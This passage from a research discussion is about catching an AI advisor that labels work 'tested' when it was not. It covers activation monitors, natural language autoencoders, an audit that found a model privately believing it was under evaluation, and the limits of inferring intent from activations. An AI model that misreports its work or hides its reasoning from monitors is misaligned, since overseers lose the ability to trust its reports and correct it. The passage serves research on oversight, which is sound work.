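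Records can show that a claim labeled "tested" was never tested, but not whether the advisor had grounds to know this. Determining that requires evidence about what the model represented internally when it chose the label. The model's written reasoning may provide some, but it is becoming less reliable for this purpose. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

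Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey writes that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool for reading a model's activations. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being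 evaluated but didn't say so.

An advisor that writes "tested" while internally representing "nobody ran this comparison" would be a similar case. If the monitor worked, it could distinguish a dishonest label from a mistaken one. But the training rewards descriptions for being useful for reconstruction, not directly for being true, so a description can read well and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their audit findings with other methods.

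Even an accurate description might not show whether a label is honest. Joshi and colleagues point out that information can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. Saying that a monitor found "no comparison" in the activations is a detection claim. Saying that the advisor knew there was no comparison and lied is an attribution claim, and to test it, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether the label changes.

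As far as we know, nobody has tried this with claim-type labels. A developer could start with pairs of simulated logs, one with a comparison of the settings and one without, and measure how often the monitor raises an alarm on honest and dishonest "tested" labels. Until then, a supervisor can use a monitor's alarms to decide which labels to check against the records first, but can't treat an alarm as proof that the advisor lied.
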